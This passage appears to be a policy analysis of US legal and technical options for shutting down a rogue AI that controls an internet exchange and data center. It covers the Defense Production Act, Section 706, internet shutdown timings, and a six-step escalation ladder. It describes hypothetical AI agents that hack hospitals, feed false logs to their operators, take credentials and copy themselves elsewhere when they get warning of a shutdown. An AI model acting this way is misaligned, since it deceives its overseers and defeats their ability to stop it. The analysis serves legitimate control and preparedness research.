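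The narrower reading seems better for an order that simply closes a facility. Officials could improve their chances by ordering a data center to switch off certain computers and hold the capacity for emergency use, since that would formally be an allocation even though it shut the computers down. A judge might still treat the order as a shutdown, and this uncertainty may help explain why members of Congress have proposed a separate AI Kill Switch Act.

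But somebody would have to challenge the order first, and the company at the example hub would be unlikely to sue because it wants its machines back. Its main worry about shutting them down might be claims from the hundreds of customers who lost service, but Section 707 protects it from damages even if the order turns out to be invalid. This protection may be the most useful part of the Act for a willing operator.

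### Cybersecurity directives

Federal cybersecurity law explicitly allows the government to order a shutdown, but few organizations are covered. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue emergency directives that bind civilian federal agencies, but not private companies or the military. In December 2020, after hackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds network-management software, CISA told agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately and report back by noon the next day. The Transportation Security Administration can issue binding security directives to pipelines and railroads, but that would not help with an internet exchange. CISA could tell civilian agencies to stop using the example hub, which might protect them but would leave the AI in control.

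### A rated order at the example hub

Officials who wanted to use the Defense Production Act at the example hub would first have to work out which department should issue the order. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules do not apply to energy, which the Energy Department handles, or to communications services covered by a 2012 executive order. Those exclusions probably cover the hub's power supply and much of its switching, the two things that the AI controls. They result from how presidents have divided the work, so a president could presumably change them, but that would take time.

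Suppose the right department does order the company to stop routing traffic. The company's directors agree at once, but the AI ignores their engineers' commands. Under the Commerce Department's allocation rules, a company that can't fully comply must notify the department immediately, explain how much it can do and why it can't do the rest, and keep complying as far as possible. The notice would not stop the traffic, but it would give officials formal evidence that the operator had lost control, which they might need before using a stronger power.

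The Act would be more useful against companies that still control their own equipment. Officials could send emergency rated orders to a manufacturer for new switches and to a security firm for technical help. The Act does not cover employment contracts, so officials could require the firm to provide the service but could not draft a particular engineer. With enough new equipment, the exchange operator could build a clean exchange in another building, and its customers could move their connections there without waiting for the AI to give up the old equipment. The suppliers might have to answer the orders within six hours, but getting the switches delivered and working could take days or weeks.

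## Closing or taking over communications: Section 706

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 expressly allows the President to close communications facilities. Officials using it to shut an internet exchange would not have to describe the closure as an allocation, as they would under the Defense Production Act. But the President must first proclaim a particular kind of emergency, and the condition is much stricter for wires than for radio.

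Congress renumbered Section 606 as Section 706 in 1984. Older documents use the old number, and the section is still numbered 606 in Title 47 of the United States Code.

### Radio and wire

Subsection (c) covers radio, and subsection (d) covers communication by wire. Under either, the President may suspend or change the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks. He may close a station or facility and have its equipment removed, or let a government department use or control it. The two subsections differ in their other terms, according to the United States Code.

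| | Radio, subsection (c) | Wire, subsection (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A proclaimed war, threat of war, "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency," or a need to preserve American neutrality | A proclaimed "state or threat of war involving the United States" |
| What the President may close | Any radio station, and some devices that could serve as navigational aids | Any facility or station for wire communication |
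| Time limit | None stated | Six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress resolves |

Mobile networks count as radio, so after a hurricane a president could close a city's mobile masts by proclaiming a disaster. To close the exchange that carries the city's internet traffic, the president would have to proclaim at least a threat of war.

Subsection (c), which has the easier trigger, does not let the President close a data center just because its computers give off weak radio waves. He may change FCC rules for anything "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations," but he may close only radio stations and devices suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles, and servers are neither. Congress added the navigational devices in 1951 because an enemy might find them useful.

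The time limit on the President's power over wire communications is weak because Congress lost its means of ending that power early. Congress meant to do so by a resolution of both houses that the President could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down that kind of congressional check but left the powers with the President, as the writer David Frum explained on a podcast in November 2026. He warned that President Trump's emergency powers were broad enough that "he could take over the internet," according to Raw Story's *Trump sitting on emergency powers to 'take over the internet'* (2026). Congress can still repeal Section 706, but the President could veto the repeal.

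If a government department uses or controls a facility, the owner is entitled to just compensation. The section provides no payment for a closure, so an owner who lost business because of one would need another legal basis for a claim. Anyone who willfully disobeys an order faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The maximum fine for a company is $5,000, half of what the Defense Production Act allows. A person who disobeys in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to 20 years in prison.

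Once the President has made the proclamation and findings, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy may exercise these powers for him. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Executive Policy* (1990) makes the director the central authority over the country's telecommunications in a wartime emergency. The office doesn't run any networks, so it would presumably depend on other agencies and the companies' staff.

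### How Congress added wires

The President's emergency power over radio comes from the Radio Act of 1912. The law professor David Opderbeck writes in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* that President Wilson used that law to put every radio station under the Navy during the First World War. Wilson took over the telephone system in 1918 under a separate law, which lapsed after the war. The Communications Act of 1934 therefore gave the President emergency control of radio but not of wires.

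In June 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, Assistant Solicitor General Charles Fahy advised on the President's power to control messages leaving the country. His opinion, the Justice Department's *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* (1941), confirmed that the Communications Act contained no emergency power over cables. Fahy believed the President could still control them as Commander in Chief, through the Army or Navy, but thought a new law desirable "to put the matter beyond doubt."

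By December 18, 1941, eleven days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce had approved a bill to extend Section 706 to wire communications. In *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), the committee explained that the government might have to close or use some facilities "without any delay whatsoever." It said the government could not stop to negotiate with several thousand independent telephone companies, or with the other businesses that owned thousands of miles of wire. The committee added that no agency planned to take over communications in general. The bill became law on January 26, 1942. It gave the President the same three powers over wires that he had over radio, but left out the wording on public peril, disaster and other emergencies.

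In 1947, Congress declared that World War II and the national emergencies proclaimed in 1939 and 1941 were over for the purposes of Section 706. A president today would need a new proclamation.

President Roosevelt used these war powers three days after Pearl Harbor, when he issued an order on the use and control of radio stations. The telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce is therefore wrong about radio when he claims, in Jurist's *No Congressional Approval Needed*, that no president has ever invoked them. Matthew Conaty, a communications researcher and former FCC lawyer, told the broadcaster GBH that presidents have used the law only in "a few sporadic cases" since the First World War, though they have kept it in their plans for a nationwide disaster. No president has used it directly on the internet.

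### The "kill switch" debate

Section 706 had been forgotten, and interest in it may have revived only because senators proposed a new power over the internet. The Cybersecurity Act of 2009, a bill that never passed, would have let the President declare a "cybersecurity emergency" and order the shutdown of internet traffic to and from compromised critical infrastructure. Critics called the bill an internet "kill switch." It set no time limit and provided for no court review, as Opderbeck explains in *Cybersecurity and Executive Power*.

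In June 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced another bill with emergency powers, which drew the same criticism. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worried that the government could shut down or limit traffic on private systems, according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010).

The sponsors answered that the President already had such a power. In his opening statement on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's bill, *S. 3480, The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*, Lieberman said that under Section 706 the President "could arguably take over or shut down much of the nation's communications systems." He compared that power to a sledgehammer and his bill to a scalpel, because the bill required emergency measures to be the least disruptive that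 would work. In a fact sheet, *Myth v Reality* (2011), the bill's supporters left out "arguably" and described the existing authority as "nearly unchecked."

People still quote the interpretation of Section 706 in the committee's formal report. The senators understood the section to let the President take over wire communications and, if he chose, "shut a network down." But they were not sure that he could order anything milder, such as blocking one malicious signature, a pattern that identifies a piece of hostile software. They also doubted that he could make a power plant protect its computer networks.

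They were probably right about the power plant, which is not a communications facility. It would be odd, though, if a president could close a network but not have one virus blocked on it. Fahy had considered a similar question about radio in 1941, and thought that a president who could take over a station could instead control it just enough to stop a single message, or part of one. Subsection (d) contains the same phrase, "use or control," so by Fahy's reasoning a government department could take control of one switch at an exchange and block one kind of traffic. The department would need technicians who could do that, because the subsection does not mention ordering the owner to filter anything.

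The committee's statement that the President may shut a network down is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The senators wanted to show that their bill would restrain him, so they had a reason to describe his existing power as enormous. One committee's understanding in 2010 also does not settle what Congress meant in 1942. Critics of the power have quoted the statement ever since, including Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC commissioner, in a speech covered by Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*, and the former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler, in Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*.

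### The argument that Section 706 covers the internet

To use the wire power lawfully on an internet hub that had fallen into the wrong hands, and to get away with it in court, a president would need three premises:

1. An internet exchange or data center is a "facility or station for wire communication."
2. A cyberattack or a rogue AI can be a "threat of war."
3. Courts would defer to the President's judgment.

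An internet exchange fits the words "wire communication" well, since it exists to pass signals between networks. The House committee wrote in 1941 that "wire" included cables, and it had in mind wires owned by companies that were not public carriers. So it should not matter that an exchange is not a telephone company.

Section 706's power to close applies to "any facility," and only the power to suspend FCC rules clearly depends on the FCC having made some. This weakens the objection that the section concerns only the networks that the FCC regulates. In line with that objection, Opderbeck suggests that supporters of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not interfere with the traffic they carry, may have given the President emergency powers over the internet by encouraging the FCC to claim authority there.

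A data center is a harder case because many of its computers store or process information but transmit little of it. A company renting space in one to train an AI model could reasonably argue that its machines are not a communications facility, although the switches and cables connecting them might be.

The Communications Act does not define war, which gives the "threat of war" premise some support. Federal regulations don't clarify the term, since they define a "wartime emergency" as a crisis that permits the use of Section 706. Conaty argues in *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that cyberattacks make war even harder to define because they blur the line between attack and defense. He also points out that the Trump administration has already stretched the meaning of such words by treating the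 presence of a Venezuelan gang as a wartime invasion so that it could deport members under an eighteenth-century law. If a foreign military launched a cyberattack on the American power grid, a president could proclaim a threat of war without stretching the term's meaning.

But a rogue AI with no state behind it fits the phrase "threat of war" poorly. Congress let disasters and other national emergencies trigger the power over radio but not the power over wire. That difference would have no effect if any sufficiently dangerous event counted as a threat of war. War also normally requires an enemy that wages it, and software that nobody sent is more like a disaster. To close the internet, a president must proclaim a state or threat of war and also find that closing it is in the "interest of the national security". Wheeler overlooks the proclamation when he writes that this interest is enough.

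At first, officials may not know whether a state is involved. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it did not know whose model was responsible. A president with evidence pointing abroad could proclaim a threat of war in good faith. If investigators then traced the AI to an engineer's mistake, the president's authority over wire communications would last at most six more months.

Courts have deferred to presidents on this subject before. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), which concerned the wartime telephone takeover, the Supreme Court declined to review what it called "a mere excess or abuse of discretion in exerting a power given." In *Bendix Aviation Corp. v. FCC*, a Korean War-era case, the court dismissed an objection to the FCC's reassignment of radio bands for civil defense, citing "the increasing menace of the forces of communist aggression." Conaty calls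 the case law "enormously deferential," though most of it is more than a century old.

*Dakota Central* may be of limited help to a president. Congress had authorized that takeover for "the present war," so the existence of a war was not at issue. The Supreme Court also distinguished abuse of a power from "a want of power." A company could therefore argue that a president who acts without a real threat of war is not abusing a power over wires but lacks that power altogether. The argument might well succeed, but perhaps not in time to keep the company's network running. Rosenworcel warned that a president would need only an opinion from the Attorney General to begin a shutdown, and Wheeler noted that judicial review is slow.

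### Attempts to repeal or narrow the power

When Lieberman, Collins and Carper reintroduced their bill in 2011, just after Egypt's government cut off the country's internet, they added a clause denying the President any authority to "shut down the Internet," under Section 706 or otherwise. Collins called the existing law "a crude sledgehammer built for another time and technology," according to the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2011). The bill did not pass, and its 2012 successor gave the President no express emergency power. Opderbeck called that omission "something of a ruse," because Section 706 still existed.

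Senators Rand Paul, Ron Wyden and Gary Peters proposed a more drastic remedy in the U.S. Senate's *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020* (2020), which would have removed the powers to close or take over both radio and wire facilities. Tulsi Gabbard and Thomas Massie led the House version, according to MeriTalk's *New Legislation Would Stop White House From Unplugging Telecom* (2020). The bill would have kept subsection (a), which lets a president order carriers to prioritize essential messages during a war. Conaty thinks even this power is dangerous, because a president could use it to slow websites he considered hostile. He would tie "war" to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending troops into combat, and add protection for free speech and faster court review.

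A bill from Representative Anna Eshoo would have kept all the powers but made them harder to use, as her office explains in *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*. The President could have acted only against an imminent and specific threat to human life or national security, and only by the least restrictive means available. He would have had to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours. The order would have lapsed 48 hours later unless three-fifths of each house approved it, including a quarter of the minority party. The government would also have had to compensate providers and their customers for any shutdown. Congress has passed none of these bills.

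Critics who think the power is dangerously broad mostly fear that a president would use it to silence opponents. Joyce imagines a president warning mobile companies not to carry "negative news," and Wheeler worried in 2020 that a president might invent a foreign threat around the election. Collins complained that the law was obsolete. Eshoo's office made the related point that nobody can simply switch off the internet because it is decentralized, though an order closing internet providers could have much the same effect. Her office also thought a president might conceivably need emergency power over networks one day.

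The law can be both too broad and out of date. A president willing to misdescribe a situation as a threat of war gets drastic powers over every wired network in the country, but accurately describing a runaway AI gives the president no power over wires. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes new emergency legislation that would let an oversight agency order computing and hosting companies to interrupt specified AI activity. When the government wanted to restrict an AI service in June 2026, it used export control law to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models, which in practice shut them down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

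### Section 706 at the example hub

The switches at the example hub are very likely a wire facility, and the President could sign a proclamation within minutes of deciding to, without notifying Congress first. The obstacle is that Section 706 requires a state or threat of war, and a careful attorney general would have trouble calling the AI a threat of war unless something connected it to a foreign government. A proclamation could also do harm if other countries took it literally.

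If the President issued one anyway, the most useful part of Section 706 would be the power to remove "apparatus and equipment." Even if the AI ignored commands that engineers typed, it couldn't stop a technician from unplugging a switch and carrying it out of the building. The company's engineers have keys and could do this without a presidential order, so the power would make more difference against a defiant manager who locked the doors.

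A willing company might prefer an order under the Defense Production Act. Section 706 protects carriers from liability when they give priority to essential messages, but it contains no similar protection for closing a facility. A company that closed a facility might have to rely on its contracts or general law to defend against customers' claims.

If the President instead put a government department in control of the exchange, the company would be entitled to compensation. The department's technicians would have no more control over the switches than the company's engineers. They would have to disconnect the switches and install clean software before they could run anything. Meanwhile, the AI would still control the building's power software, and Section 706 would not let the President order the electricity company to cut the supply.

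## National internet shutdowns and how fast they work

Governments outside the United States often shut down communications networks. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025 for the digital rights group Access Now, up from 304 in 2024. The count includes blocks on single services such as Telegram. Shutdowns that take a whole country offline are usually short. Between 2019 and 2025, 83 percent lasted a day or less, according to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026).

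The fastest national internet shutdowns cut off most of a country within half an hour. A state that can do this should probably be able to shut down a single hub at least as quickly.

### How a government closes a national network

The internet is made up of separately run networks. Each network holds blocks of numerical addresses for its customers' devices, and its routers announce to neighboring networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. The neighbors pass the announcement on until networks worldwide have a route. If the first network withdraws its announcements, its cables and computers still work, but outside networks no longer have a route to its addresses.

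A government usually shuts down a national network by ordering licensed carriers to withdraw their routes. It can also tell mobile operators to switch off data service, or tell carriers to keep their routes and filter the traffic. Withdrawing routes is simple, but it cuts off everyone who depends on them, including banks and ministries. Filtering takes more preparation but lets the government exempt the users it chooses.

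The legal procedure can be quick. India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, according to Rosson and Anthonio, and nearly all its shutdowns are regional, often covering a district or less. Under the country's 2024 suspension rules, the national or state home secretary signs the order, which must give reasons, define the area and last no more than 15 days. If the home secretary can't be reached, a senior official with prior authorization may sign instead, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. The government must publish the order, and a committee of other senior officials must review it within five days.

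The Indian procedure requires one signature before a shutdown, and review comes afterwards. Officials can issue a new order when the old one expires. Under earlier rules, a shutdown in Jammu and Kashmir that began in August 2019 lasted more than 550 days, which the Internet Society calls the longest on record in a democracy.

### How fast shutdowns have worked

Outsiders can time a shutdown by tracking which address blocks a country's networks announce routes for, sending small messages (probes) to devices and counting the replies, or measuring how much data moves. IODA, an outage-monitoring project at Georgia Tech, compares routes every five minutes and probes about 4.2 million address blocks at least once every ten minutes, according to its paper *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). The methods can disagree because a country may keep announcing routes while blocking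 all traffic on them.

| Shutdown | First loss to near-total loss | Method | What stayed up | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | 20 minutes for 85 percent of address blocks; under 80 minutes for 94 percent | Routing data | One provider in ten; cables crossing the country | More than 5 days |
| Iran, November 2019 | About 5 hours | Routing data and active probing | The domestic network; some banks and businesses | Almost 7 days |
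| Afghanistan, September 2025 | About 30 minutes | Traffic counts | Traces of mobile service | About 2 days |
| Iran, January 2026 | Between 15 minutes and 2¼ hours | Traffic counts | Very little at first | About 19 days |

The Egyptian figures come from Lantern's summary of *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (2011). The monitoring firm Renesys timed the main withdrawal about 20 minutes later and counted more routes, roughly 3,500, but it also found that they vanished almost simultaneously, according to LWN's *Egypt Leaves the Internet (Renesys blog)* (2011). Most of the country relied on four large internet providers (Cowie, *Egypt Leaves the Internet*, 2011), so the government needed only a few companies to obey. Mobile operators received a similar order. The founder of another monitoring service thought the providers had needed only minutes to make some simple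 changes to their routers, according to Computerwoche's *How Egypt pulled its Internet plug*. The exception to the shutdown was Noor Data Networks, which connected abroad through an undersea cable run by Telecom Italia (Williams, *How Egypt shut down the internet*, 2011).

Iran's 2019 shutdown was slower because more companies had to act. OONI's *Iran's nation-wide Internet blackout* (2019) reports that three mobile operators lost their connections at about 14:00 UTC on November 16 and that almost all other providers followed over the next five hours. OONI, which measures censorship, concluded from the uneven timing that each operator carried out the order separately and that Iran had no single "kill switch." The monitoring group NetBlocks (2019), which also counted earlier, partial cuts, described twelve hours of gradual disconnection that left connectivity at 7 percent of its normal level.

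In Afghanistan, traffic from most networks disappeared just after 12:30 UTC on September 29, 2025. One mobile carrier's traffic fell more slowly, which may be why Kabul lost its connection about half an hour after the other provinces, according to *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (Belson, 2025). Much of the country's traffic depends on a few fiber backbones, so disabling them has an outsized effect, according to *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (IODA, 2025). *Afghanistan Downs Internet to "Prevent Immorality"* (Madory, 2025) reports that telephone service and air travel also stopped. Service returned on October 1, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

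Iran had changed its method by June 2025, when it blocked traffic nationwide during its war with Israel but left its routes in place. That shutdown lasted 48½ hours, according to Georgia Tech. Iran used the same technique on January 8, 2026, amid mass protests. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) explains that nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through two gateways, the larger of which is run by a state telecom company. Data from Madory's employer, the network monitoring firm Kentik, shows traffic starting to plummet at 16:30 UTC that day and almost stopping by 18:45. A graph from the internet company Cloudflare shows it near zero by about 16:45, according to the Internet Society. The two companies count different traffic, which probably explains the difference.

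Iran kept its routes so it could give access to approved people and organizations, according to Filter.Watch (2026), which monitors the country's internet. At first this hardly worked, because the government also cut off the domestic network and even the SIM cards it had issued to privileged users.

The next shutdown was better prepared. It began on February 28, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes, and cut traffic to well below 1 percent of its earlier level, according to Cloudflare (2026). Favored users stayed online throughout. Partial restoration began on May 26, after 87 days, and traffic that day peaked at 40 percent of its maximum for the year.

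All these timings start at the first measurable loss, so they exclude the time spent on the decision, the order and any argument with the carriers. In Afghanistan, telecom operators had already negotiated with the government without changing its mind, according to the Internet Society (2025), and the Taliban had spent two weeks cutting off individual provinces. Iran had been building its domestic network since about 2012. A government that had never shut down a network before would probably need much longer than 30 minutes.

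### Objections to shutdowns and governments' replies

In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council condemned measures that intentionally prevent or disrupt access to information online in violation of human rights law. UNESCO repeated the objection in January 2026, as UN Geneva (2026) reported. Shutdowns stop people from speaking and organizing, and hide what the authorities do in the meantime. Rosson and Anthonio link 70 of the shutdowns in 2025 to grave abuses such as killings and torture. During fighting around Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a UN humanitarian official said the loss of internet was severely hindering relief work.

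The economic harm starts quickly. During Iran's 2019 shutdown, the head of one Iranian website said the site had lost 80 percent of its sales and would have to close if the connection did not come back, according to the Internet Society's *Iran (Islamic Republic of)*. In 2026, Iran's communications minister acknowledged that around 10 million people depended on the digital economy.

Governments generally justify shutdowns as protecting national security or public safety. Several shut down networks during school exams to stop cheating, and the Taliban said they wanted to "prevent immorality." Iran said that its shutdowns denied intelligence to enemies and blunted cyberattacks. The exemptions undercut this rationale, though it is not absurd during an air war. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) cites a Tehran sociologist who pointed out that military officials and diplomats kept full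 access, even though they would seem likelier targets of cyberattacks than ordinary Iranians. A government spokesperson also said that access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further."

A government that isolated one hub because an AI had taken it over would have a better reason than preventing exam cheating, and it would not have to silence anybody. But it might have trouble convincing people of this. According to Rosson and Anthonio, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns in 2025, so people who know that record have good reason to distrust an unexplained outage.

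### What a shutdown would do to an unauthorized controller

In Egypt, Iran and Afghanistan, the carriers' engineers shut down the internet by sending commands to routers they controlled. The measured speeds therefore show how fast a shutdown can be under those conditions. If an intruder or an AI controls a carrier's routers, an order to that carrier may accomplish nothing.

Neighboring networks can still isolate a hijacked hub by cutting off traffic to it and ignoring its routing announcements. Whether this ends an AI's control of the hub depends on where the AI is running. An AI that runs on computers in another country and directs the hub with stolen credentials would lose control once the connections went down, unless it had left software behind with instructions for that event. An AI that runs on servers inside the hub would keep control of the machines there. Isolation would limit the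 damage it could do elsewhere, but somebody would still have to remove it.

Isolation also has to be nearly complete, and national shutdowns seldom achieve that. By January 2026, the satellite internet service Starlink had operated in Iran without a license for more than three years, and activists kept smuggling in terminals despite the threat of the death penalty. Iran tried jamming the signal in some cities. Worldwide, governments and armed groups cut off satellite internet 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024, according to Rosson and Anthonio.

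People can also use exempted connections to get around a shutdown. Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* describes how Iranians who had such connections shared them with others until the government cracked down. During the 2019 shutdown, OONI found that some requests to look up website addresses still left the country and could in theory carry other data out very slowly. Such a connection would be too slow for video, but it might be enough to send an AI's copies a short list of instructions. Servers that people rented inside Iran also kept links to the outside, so users could relay traffic through them.

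A controller may also get some warning. On January 8, Iranian networks withdrew 98.5 percent of their IPv6 addresses, the newer of the internet's two address types, more than four hours before the main cut, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (2026). Few Iranians would have noticed, because little of the country's traffic used those addresses. But an AI running an exchange's routing would receive such withdrawals as part of its normal work, and it could spend the remaining hours copying itself elsewhere.

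### Vermeer's assessment for RAND

Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) assumes that an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it threatens humanity and the survival of the US government. Vermeer asks whether the United States, acting alone, could shut down the global internet at short notice to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. He doubts that it could, and he considers three ways of trying.

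The first would repeat Egypt's method on a global scale. The companies that run the internet's backbone, known as Tier 1 providers, would all withdraw their routes at nearly the same time, making almost the whole internet unreachable. Washington would need to control most or all of these companies, but no official list of them exists, and Vermeer thinks most are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems would probably detect the disruption, and some networks might automatically reverse or filter the changes. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks it controlled.

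Another option is to attack the domain name system, the internet directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more feasible because nine of the twelve organizations that operate its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also manage without the directory by storing the numerical addresses it needed. The directory exists mainly because people find names easier to remember, so losing it would hurt people more than it would hurt the AI.

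The last option is for crews to physically disconnect internet exchanges and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, and disconnecting them all would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of traffic. The rest could move over private links, satellites and smaller exchanges.

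Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organize its removal without the internet. Vermeer concludes that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis and put most of their effort into preventing one.

His reasoning also suggests why a purely American shutdown would be harder than an Egyptian or Iranian one. Egypt had four main providers, and Iran has two international gateways, one of them controlled by a state company. American networks belong to many independent companies with their own routing policies, cables and private connections to each other. Even if the President could lawfully use Section 706, officials would have to get orders to all the important carriers and get them to act together. Vermeer thinks that forcing every US-based Tier 1 provider to withdraw its routes might isolate the country from the rest of the world. Smaller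 networks could presumably keep exchanging traffic within the country, as could an AI using them.

Vermeer's pessimism about a global shutdown is persuasive for an AI that has already spread worldwide. It applies much less to an AI that controls one facility, and he deliberately leaves out local measures such as separating part of a network from the rest. Redundancy defeats a global shutdown, but it helps when officials want to isolate a single hub, because most other networks can keep working without that hub.

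### Isolating the example hub

Isolating the example hub wouldn't require a national shutdown. The company could ask the exchange's member networks to switch off their connections to the hub, and ask the carriers that serve the data center to stop passing on its routes. If any refused, officials could look for a legal power to order them. The networks and carriers control their own routers, so each could probably act within minutes of deciding to. Reaching all of them would take longer, and at an exchange as large as Frankfurt's, somebody would surely miss the message. Requests sent by email might also pass through the AI's own switches.

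Unplugging the fiber-optic cables by hand would be more reliable. The company's engineers would need an accurate list of every line, including private ones that tenants had ordered, and would have to search for mobile modems and satellite terminals. This could take hours in a large data center, and the first disconnection would alert the AI.

This would do far less harm than a national shutdown. Most member networks would reroute their traffic, though some of the other routes might become congested. Businesses with computers in the data center would be worse off, because their services would be offline until the engineers reconnected them. A hospital that kept its records there might need help immediately. Officials would want to know about such tenants before anyone disconnected any cables.

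If the AI had been directing the hub from elsewhere, the engineers could then start replacing the compromised software. If it was running inside the data center, it could no longer reach the outside world but could still use the power software to keep its own servers running and switch off the ones the engineers needed.

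## Cutting off a data center's electricity

An AI needs electricity to run on a data center's servers, so "just pull the plug" is a common reply to warnings that an AI might get out of control. This sounds sensible for a hub too, because the electricity company is outside the building and has its own switches, which the AI may be unable to interfere with.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), written for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, considers whether the United States could stop an escaped AI tomorrow by cutting its power. It concludes that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law." If private companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be a court order, with disconnection from the grid as a weak fallback.

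The main obstacle to cutting off a data center's electricity is legal, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026). Power grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because an AI running there is harming people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the AI could have copied itself to another site.

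### The six-step ladder

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in order of escalation. They put cutting the power last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI's activity | The developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
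| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data center's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compel other companies to disconnect the facility from the internet | Network carriers, internet exchanges and the data center's operator | Officials miss a connection, or the law is unsuitable or untested |
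| 6 | Cut off grid electricity | The electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Some of the early steps have already gone badly in practice, as in OpenAI's ten-day shutdown of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in.

The last step matters only if the others fail. Colgan and colleagues list four ways they could fail: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the AI has turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. These failures are likely to occur together, because a capable AI could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it. Multiplying four small probabilities would therefore understate the risk.

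### The scenario in rented space

In the white paper's deliberately undramatic example, a medium-sized company licenses an advanced AI model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data center space. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and electricity companies. It creates new credentials for itself and collects payments disguised as consulting fees. The company notices nothing because the agent feeds it false logs.

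Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous AI agent for their scenario because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if an AI threatened civilization. If hospitals were losing money and data but were still open, an electricity company's lawyers would probably want to see a valid order before the company disconnected a data center that other businesses also use.

The power cut is also easier in this scenario than it might be, because officials know where the agent is running and it can't quickly move. According to the paper, some agents seem able to transfer themselves rapidly to almost any device, and cutting the power would be unlikely to stop those. Running a finished model also takes much less computing power than training it, so an agent could run at many smaller sites that are harder to find.

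The paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail today, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Even a president with clear legal power would still face the first two.

### Emergency orders under Section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue emergency orders in situations that include a sudden increase in demand for electricity and a shortage of electricity or of equipment to generate or transmit it. The secretary may then require "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as he thinks will best meet the emergency. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) quotes this wording.

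All the actions on that list concern supplying electricity, so an order to stop supplying one customer fits them badly. During a real shortage, the secretary could perhaps order a company to deliver power to homes ahead of a data center, which would resemble rationing under the Defense Production Act. But an AI takeover does not make electricity scarce. The secretary's 2026 findings also cite "other causes," which suggests that the conditions for issuing an order may be broader than the list of things he can order.

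In 2026 the Department of Energy repeatedly used Section 202(c) for nearly the opposite of a shutdown. In January, during Winter Storm Fern, its *Order No. 202-26-06* authorized the grid operator PJM to make data centers and other large customers run their backup generators. PJM could do this only as a last resort, just before or during the most serious level of energy emergency, when electricity companies may have to cut off ordinary customers. Running the generators leaves more power on the grid for everyone else while keeping the data centers' computers on.

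PJM applied for a similar order during the summer heat, on June 27, and the secretary issued it on June 30, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). On July 3, PJM asked for an extension because the hot weather was continuing, and reported that conditions the previous evening had nearly forced it to call on the backup generators. The secretary extended the order the same day, until July 7. PJM applied for another order on July 13, and it ran from July 14 to July 21, according to the department.

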